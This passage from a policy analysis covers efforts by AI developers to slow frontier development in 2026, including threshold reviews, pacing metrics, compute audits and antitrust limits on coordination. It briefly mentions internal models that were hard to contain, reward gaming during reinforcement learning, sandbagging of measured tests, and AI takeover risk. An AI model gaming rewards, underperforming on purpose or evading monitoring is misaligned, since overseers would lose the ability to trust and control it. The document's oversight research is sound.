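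AP (2026) reported the finding as acceleration amid calls to slow down. The contrast is fair, but the estimate does not show that Anthropic ignored its own call, because it covers progress since October 2025 and METR's staff left less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay. The estimate also supports Amodei's first reason for wanting a slowdown, that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

### Anthropic's threshold and the models it had not released

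METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two would have crossed the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety framework. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true factor was above two.

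METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

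Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's figures are consistent with that distinction. If progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above it.

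If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to say so. The delay did little harm if METR is right that the risk was low, but it shows that a developer can be late to recognise a danger it is watching for when the evidence is ambiguous and it interprets its own rules. Crossing the threshold did not automatically require a pause, because Anthropic's duties to delay also depend on what its rivals are doing.

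Two weeks later, on 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

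OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack showed that Anthropic is right about this. A company could look cautious by no longer releasing its best models, while still using them to build their successors.

The report relies on insiders' accounts, and "many" could mean anywhere from dozens to thousands of people. It is still good evidence that concern had spread well beyond the chief executives and had not yet stopped the companies from building models their own staff feared.

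### Self-interest, competition or early restraint?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected from the start that the leaders' calls to slow down were insincere. Late on 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping the rules in its own favour. The other possibility, he said, was an "election-season psyop".

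The companies have done better on this test than he seems to have expected. OpenAI paused training within two weeks, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model. No law required either step. Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections, so it is less likely to have been an election-season trick.

Passing the test does not rule out self-interest, though. A company that wanted to influence new rules might accept a six-week delay to look responsible. Lawmakers were under pressure to act in September, and Senator Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman himself partly justified the cost by the need to maintain confidence that American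 companies were developing AI responsibly. A company that had just raised $81 billion could also afford expensive testing rules more easily than a new competitor could.

Amodei's proposals are some evidence against the charge. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. A company looking mainly for favourable regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly supports both proposals.

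Another explanation is that the leaders are sincere but competition limits their caution. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. ABC News lists profit and pushback from President Trump as further obstacles.

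The size of the concessions supports this explanation. Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race where it thinks rivals are a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. A delay based on the danger alone would last until the problem was solved. Amodei has offered to extend the delay beyond January, so Anthropic might wait that long, but he has not said how long it would wait if a rival caught up.

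A worried company could also stay in the race without trying to lead it. Amodei's answer is that a successful company can spread good practices by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

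Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and encouraging others to join both. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. He also worries that job candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

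RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's choice with rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60 percent when another company does, Anthropic would worsen the odds by stopping alone. For example, if Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race gives a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, and leaving gives 60. But leaving would be better if it made the remaining companies careful enough to raise that 60 percent above 70. The argument also relies on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and its rivals could make the same calculation in their own favour.

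The most hopeful explanation is that the companies have only just begun to hold back. In July their employees asked for the means to slow down. In September OpenAI stopped training after an incident, and in November Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for one. This progression is encouraging, but it consists of very few decisions by two companies.

These explanations can all be partly true. Self-interest alone does not explain the November delay well, because Anthropic risked part of its lead and did not ask for the protections that would have helped it most. The evidence so far suggests that competition has limited the companies' caution but has not eliminated it. January will be a better test. If Anthropic's security or alignment is still not good enough then and a rival is about to overtake it, the company will have to either relax its standard or risk losing its lead.

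### Slower than what?

Measuring a slowdown requires knowing what developers would otherwise have done, and nobody outside the companies knows that. Anthropic's plans for its next model were private. It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks if it had intended to start in early November, but not at all if it had always intended to start in January.

Even if METR repeated its measurement, the result could not show whether developers had slowed down. Suppose a company that is improving its models at twice its old rate stops completely for six weeks in a year. It would still make about as much progress that year as it used to make in 1.8 years. The difference between 1.8 and 2 is much smaller than METR's margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic delayed only pretraining and could continue its other research, so the real effect would be even smaller.

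Faster progress can also hide restraint. If AI's help would have raised a company's rate of progress to 2.5 times its old level, but caution kept it to 2 times, an outsider would see only that progress had doubled, just as they would if the company had not held back and AI's help had merely doubled the rate.

Researchers often address this problem with a comparison group, but four leading companies endorsed the slowdown on the same day. Chinese developers did not endorse it, but they started from behind and work under American export controls. Some also train their models on the outputs of American ones, so a slowdown in the United States could slow those developers too.

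Developers could make a future slowdown easier to judge by giving an outside evaluator their training plans, including start dates and the computing power they expect to use. The evaluator could then compare the plans with what happened, without publishing anything that would help a rival. Developers would need to share the plans before deciding to slow down, because a plan written afterwards could make almost any schedule look like a delay.

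## How could developers slow down together and check one another?

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it risked letting its rivals catch up. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed reducing this risk by having other developers stop related work too if one developer's model turned out to be dangerous.

### Pausing after one company's failed test

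The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the dangerous ability and take suitable precautions.
5. They resume the paused work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

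A developer that would have to stop alone after a failed test has a reason not to look very hard for danger. It would lose less by finding danger if its competitors stopped too. Each company would still want to define "related work" narrowly, and the leading company could argue that its own models were different.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance on when they would all pause, if competition law allows it. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and promise to pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

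Developers put the first two steps into their safety frameworks, and the events of July 2026 came close to testing the third. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after the Hugging Face break-in, but each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, as in the voluntary version. No public agreement yet requires one developer to stop when another's model fails a test.

### What developers could limit

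Most proposals made since the July letter are for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that "no one knows what that means" and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. The table compares the main proposals.

| What to limit | What someone would measure | How a developer could obey the rule and still speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a training run | Arithmetic operations used in training | Use better algorithms |
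| Rate of capability gain | Benchmark scores, or how well a model predicts text | Do badly on the chosen tests on purpose, or improve in ways they miss |
| Share of computing power for capability research | Records of every job the company runs | Relabel the research, or do it on someone else's computers |
| Use of AI in AI research | Age or ability of the models that researchers use | Use an almost finished model, or call a strong one a minor update |
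| Release dates | Public launches | Keep the best models inside the company and use them to build the next ones |
| Progress without an accepted safety case | Whether reviewers accept the argument | Find lenient reviewers |

Release dates are the easiest of these to check but probably the least useful, because a developer can have stronger models that it hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best one the public could use.

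### Why a limit on training compute would miss so much

Outsiders can check computing power more easily than most things a developer does. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Regulators have therefore used it to decide which models need attention, often setting a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

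On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that make this threshold look badly placed. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability came mostly from algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records.

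IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks it trains more efficiently.

A lower threshold would go out of date too. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. Two years from now, a developer that kept every training run just under 10^26 operations could build what would take nine times as much computing power today. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 25 months of progress.

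### Measuring the model instead

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the same thing on a logarithmic scale. Lower is better for both, and unlike a count of operations, both fall when better algorithms improve pretraining.

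Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a particular safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Developers may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

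The main weakness of this measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Radar Digital gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss. The companies measured loss on different text, so the comparison between them is rough, but a limit on loss alone would have missed a lot of progress.

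Kaplan also warns that developers would respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe as well as more capable, because they can learn to game their rewards during this stage.

Companies would also need to measure loss in the same way. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits the same text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 70. A company that splits the passage into 100 tokens would report a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 125 would report 0.56, and its model would seem to have gone far past the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

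Deliberate cheating may be a bigger problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees the measure's faults but wants every frontier developer to publish its perplexity figures. That seems right, because outsiders can get an early warning from a flawed measure even if it makes a poor legal limit.

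Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building new systems. The ability tests could use an index like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. But METR analysed Anthropic's version of that index in several ways, and its estimates of the recent speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a rule allowed at most 1.5 times, Anthropic could cite one analysis to show it had complied, and a critic could cite another to dispute that.

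METR staff report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure with tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Taking computing power away from research

A developer can also slow down by using less computing power to improve its models and more to serve customers or study safety. This limits experiments as well as large training runs, so it should slow the discovery of better algorithms too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, included such a plan among four options that the AI Futures Project published in August:

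- **A temporary pause:** companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares:** for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes.
- **A cap on models used for AI research:** for example, researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling:** for example, outside assessors would have to put a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month.

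Lifland and colleagues recommend either the minimum shares or the cap on research models, but think the risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it well. Their example ceiling of 1 percent a month is not very strict, because a company that used all of it every month would create about an 11 percent risk over a year.

The publication rule is a clever part of the minimum shares because it means auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would have to publish the results, where its rivals could use them.

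In November the group put forward a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would limit capability research to 15 percent of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable.

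In their example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research before the limit, so the cut would be very large. But the limit caps only the share of computing power used for this research, so the research would return to its old level once the company's total computing power had grown 4.4 times. If the total doubled every year, this would take a little over two years.

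Larsen and Dean also describe how to check the figures. A company would log every job it runs, with the person responsible and the hours of computing used, then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

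The random sample could reveal even a small amount of mislabelling. If a company had mislabelled 10 percent of the computing power in that category, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled. If it had mislabelled 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent for one disclosure but 97 percent over six. These figures assume that readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

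That is a big assumption, because much research improves both safety and capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count unclear cases as capability research. They would rather restrict some harmless projects than let companies relabel harmful ones. A company might also move the work to unreported outside computers. In the fuller version of their plan, Dean and Larsen estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing power, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

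Giving safety research more computing power might help even without a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move some computing power from customers to safety research. In the model, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by no more than another percentage point under the rules Gan tested. But the model assumes that the regulator can delay new abilities only for a limited time and that safety research reliably turns computing power into protection. If researchers mainly need time to understand each new AI system, delay would be more valuable than these results imply.

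### A speed limit on AI building AI

Amodei wants American law to set speed limits that would prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's own first step is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones. The AI Futures Project gives an example of nine months, which is almost twenty times as long.

The length of the wait would matter a lot if models improved quickly. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and each makes its researchers 10 percent faster than the last. Waiting nine months to use each model would keep them four or five models behind and slow their work by about a third, while waiting 14 days would slow it by about 2 percent.

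A developer could keep to the dates in either rule and still defeat its purpose, for example by letting researchers use an almost finished version of a model before the waiting period for the official version began. It could also secretly use the newest model on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a waiting rule needs verified accounts of how developers allocate their computing power.

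A regulator might prefer to limit the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so an outside evaluator would need to repeat the work before anyone could base a limit on it.

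It is also hard to tell how much AI's help has sped up progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company may have sped up because it started large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a limit on AI's role in research would have slowed Anthropic less than METR's estimate suggests.

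### Waiting for an accepted safety case

All these rules limit speed without requiring a direct assessment of whether a system is safe. OpenAI has instead been moving towards requiring developers to justify a training run before it continues. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a similar plan in which a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model.

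Westover thinks this would stop companies too late, when disaster is already close. It also would not stop thieves from taking a company's algorithms and using them carelessly. OpenAI's version avoids part of the problem because it applies during training, before deployment.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Honest reviewers would then have to reject every case, which would amount to a pause. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead reviewers to approve weak cases instead, so that companies carry on as before but with official approval. The uncertain results of Astra's tests somewhat support his worry.

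### Evaluators inside the companies

Whatever limit developers choose, someone has to check that they keep to it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access to its systems and data as its internal risk teams have. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them.

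METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and let METR interview staff. METR thought its methods at the time would not work against a company that tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

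Anthropic invited METR back that summer, which is a good sign for METR's independence. But the company still decides whom to invite, and it could redact METR's autumn report. METR was free to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

That may be enough for some purposes. A rival can decide whether to slow down without knowing how Anthropic trains its models, as long as a trustworthy person confirms, for instance, that Anthropic used no more than 15 percent of its computing power for capability research. Evaluators could publish that without giving away anything useful to a competitor.

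Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside some banks. Those supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even supervisors with legal power can still act too slowly. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had noticed problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

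OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman promised in September to follow Anthropic's example, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days and a list of agreed questions, much less access than an employee has. A company that wanted its rivals to trust a slowdown would have to let evaluators look for problems it had not chosen.

METR staff have now worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's role resembles that of the single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, except that neither company has promised to stop if METR finds a danger at the other.

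### When checking changes a developer's choice

Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. This trust matters most in an assurance game. In the higher-danger version of the earlier example, a developer slowed down only if it was at least 75 percent sure that its rival would too.

Suppose a developer is 60 percent sure that its rival has slowed down, and an auditor then confirms it. If the auditor clears 95 percent of honest companies and 20 percent of cheats, the developer should become about 88 percent sure, which is enough for it to slow down too. If the auditor instead clears half of the cheats, the developer becomes only 74 percent sure and keeps racing. A mediocre audit might therefore leave the developer's decision unchanged, even though it makes both companies look more responsible.

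Frequent checks also limit the lead that a cheating developer can build before its rivals notice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a lead can end pacing. Disclosures every two weeks would leave a cheating developer little time to get ahead, as long as the auditor could check them quickly.

None of this would persuade a developer that prefers to race. In the lower-danger version of the game, a developer would keep racing even if an auditor proved that its rival had slowed down. To get it to slow down, someone would have to make racing less profitable or convince it that the danger was greater than it thought.

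## Is it lawful for competitors to slow down together, and what have governments done?

An auditor can help developers trust one another to keep a promise to slow down, but the promise itself may be illegal. US courts can rule against an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, whatever their motive. A developer that is willing to slow down only if the others do must therefore be careful how it tells them.

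### What rivals may do together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Under the per se rule, they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements to limit output, and that a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

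Without an agreement, there is no offence under Section 1. MLex (2026) gives the classic example of two gas stations on opposite sides of a street. They may raise their prices to the same level at nearly the same time if each is only watching the other, but not if they collude. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise each pause some training after the Hugging Face break-in.

| What developers do | Example | Legal risk |
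|---|---|---|
| Make parallel decisions | Each pauses training after the same incident, without consulting the others | Low |
| Exchange information | They tell one another how an agent escaped, or when they plan to train their next models | Low for security flaws, higher for commercial plans |
| Share safety standards | They agree on how to test a sandbox | Moderate, and higher if the standard keeps products off the market |
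| Agree to slow down | Each promises to delay training if the others do | High |

Legal uncertainty can discourage even useful exchanges of information. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun helping one another detect rivals that copy their models by collecting the outputs, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. An earlier article in Lawfare, a legal publication, says cooperation that requires access to unreleased models and private safety research may be riskier still.

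Felstead applies competition law to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one developer's failed test leads others to pause. Voluntary pauses carry little legal risk, but a formal agreement to pause carries a lot. The scheme is easier to defend if each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

He points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. This is awkward in an assurance game, where rivals need confidence in each other, because the clearest way to give that confidence is also the easiest to attack in court.

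### A safety defence that failed

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The ban was part of the society's code of ethics and meant that a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee.

The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. So a developer can't rely on persuading a court that competition in AI is too dangerous.

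The case does not rule out every joint safety measure. The engineers had restricted bargaining over price, and governments could protect the public from bad engineering in other ways. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause after a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

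*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association could adopt ethical standards forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. To qualify for the rule of reason, the standards would have to correct a market failure and not directly affect prices or output. The paper claims only that there is a reasonable argument for judging them under that rule, not that they would survive it. A ban on testing hacking agents without a checked sandbox might qualify, but a ban on training larger models before June would have much more trouble because it limits output directly.

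### The suit against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

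Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the companies invented the danger.

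The plaintiffs also allege that the companies coordinated privately, with representatives meeting regularly in a working group since July, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that they pay the same price for worse models than competition would have produced, whereas subscribers usually complain that a price went up. They concede that no effect on the products has appeared yet. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less. Their loss would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised from investors in November, so an injunction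 against working together might matter more to the companies. Executives also have a personal reason for caution, because the Justice Department can prosecute illegal agreements as crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, which do not limit output, and Musk and Hassabis did not name anything their companies would do. The working group could be stronger evidence of an agreement if its members discussed training schedules, but nobody has shown that they did. Amodei later described Anthropic's own steps as "voluntary and unilateral", which is also the legally safest way to describe a delay.

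By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No judge had ruled on the allegations or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer as warning that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". His clients object to the companies acting without regulation or an exemption, but not to their asking for either.

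### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei and Altman disagree less than their statements suggest. Altman was talking about public confidence in OpenAI's safety work, and a company can let evaluators in without promising its rivals anything. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Developers can probably start without an exemption, as Altman says, but they would probably need some legal protection to agree on limits, as Amodei says.

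Most antitrust specialists who have commented prefer something short of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a group of unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably stops regulators from weighing safety against lost competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

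Guidance would help with shared tests and incident reports, but it would give weak protection to an agreed slowdown. A letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. A waiver from a federal agency wouldn't stop them either, unless Congress had given the agency power to block such suits.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. The two requests are compatible,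 though, because a company might want rules that apply to everyone and permission to coordinate until those rules arrive.

European law is stricter in its wording but leaves more room for a defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", which describes pacing almost exactly. However, companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021) identifies possible conflicts between this law and several kinds of cooperation that researchers had proposed for safety, and suggests ways to reduce them.

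Developers could argue that their customers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe along with everyone else. They would still have to show that a slowdown was necessary and that better isolation or testing would not have been enough. That would be difficult to prove because experts disagree about how hard alignment is.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Samuel Hammond, the economist who wants buffers between large steps in capability, thinks an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act is probably the best option in the time available. In a statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Hammond proposes an industry consortium with narrow antitrust protection. Its members would share safety practices, report incidents, and pay for an independent organisation to test models and monitor their use inside the companies. The consortium would also enforce a procedure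 for coordinated delays.

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act lets the president or a delegated official ask companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the companies' meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A participant sued under federal or state antitrust law for carrying out the agreement can use it as a defence, unless the participant's purpose was to break antitrust law.

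This would protect companies from suits like the subscribers', which guidance can't do, and it wouldn't need a new law. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the same power to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. But that agreement was meant to increase supply, and a deal to hold products back would be a much less familiar use of the Act. The delays would be easier to defend if officials tied them to a particular threat, such as agents that can attack power stations.

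Participation under section 708 would also remain voluntary, so a developer that preferred to race could decline to take part. The process has to start with the president, whose administration has called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging".

### From resistance to the White House Accord

President Trump at first rejected the September calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and said that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he announced that he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

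Ten days later, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

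The commitments are voluntary, and none of these deadlines requires anyone to slow down. Auditors could still make a slowdown easier by checking what each company does, and the standards could matter a lot if they specify when a company must stop a training run. But hiring an auditor within four weeks is much easier than fixing the problems the auditor finds.

The president's signature also doesn't make an agreed slowdown lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. Developers that want to add a joint limit on the pace of development to the Accord would still need section 708 or a new law.

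### Could Congress make developers slow down?

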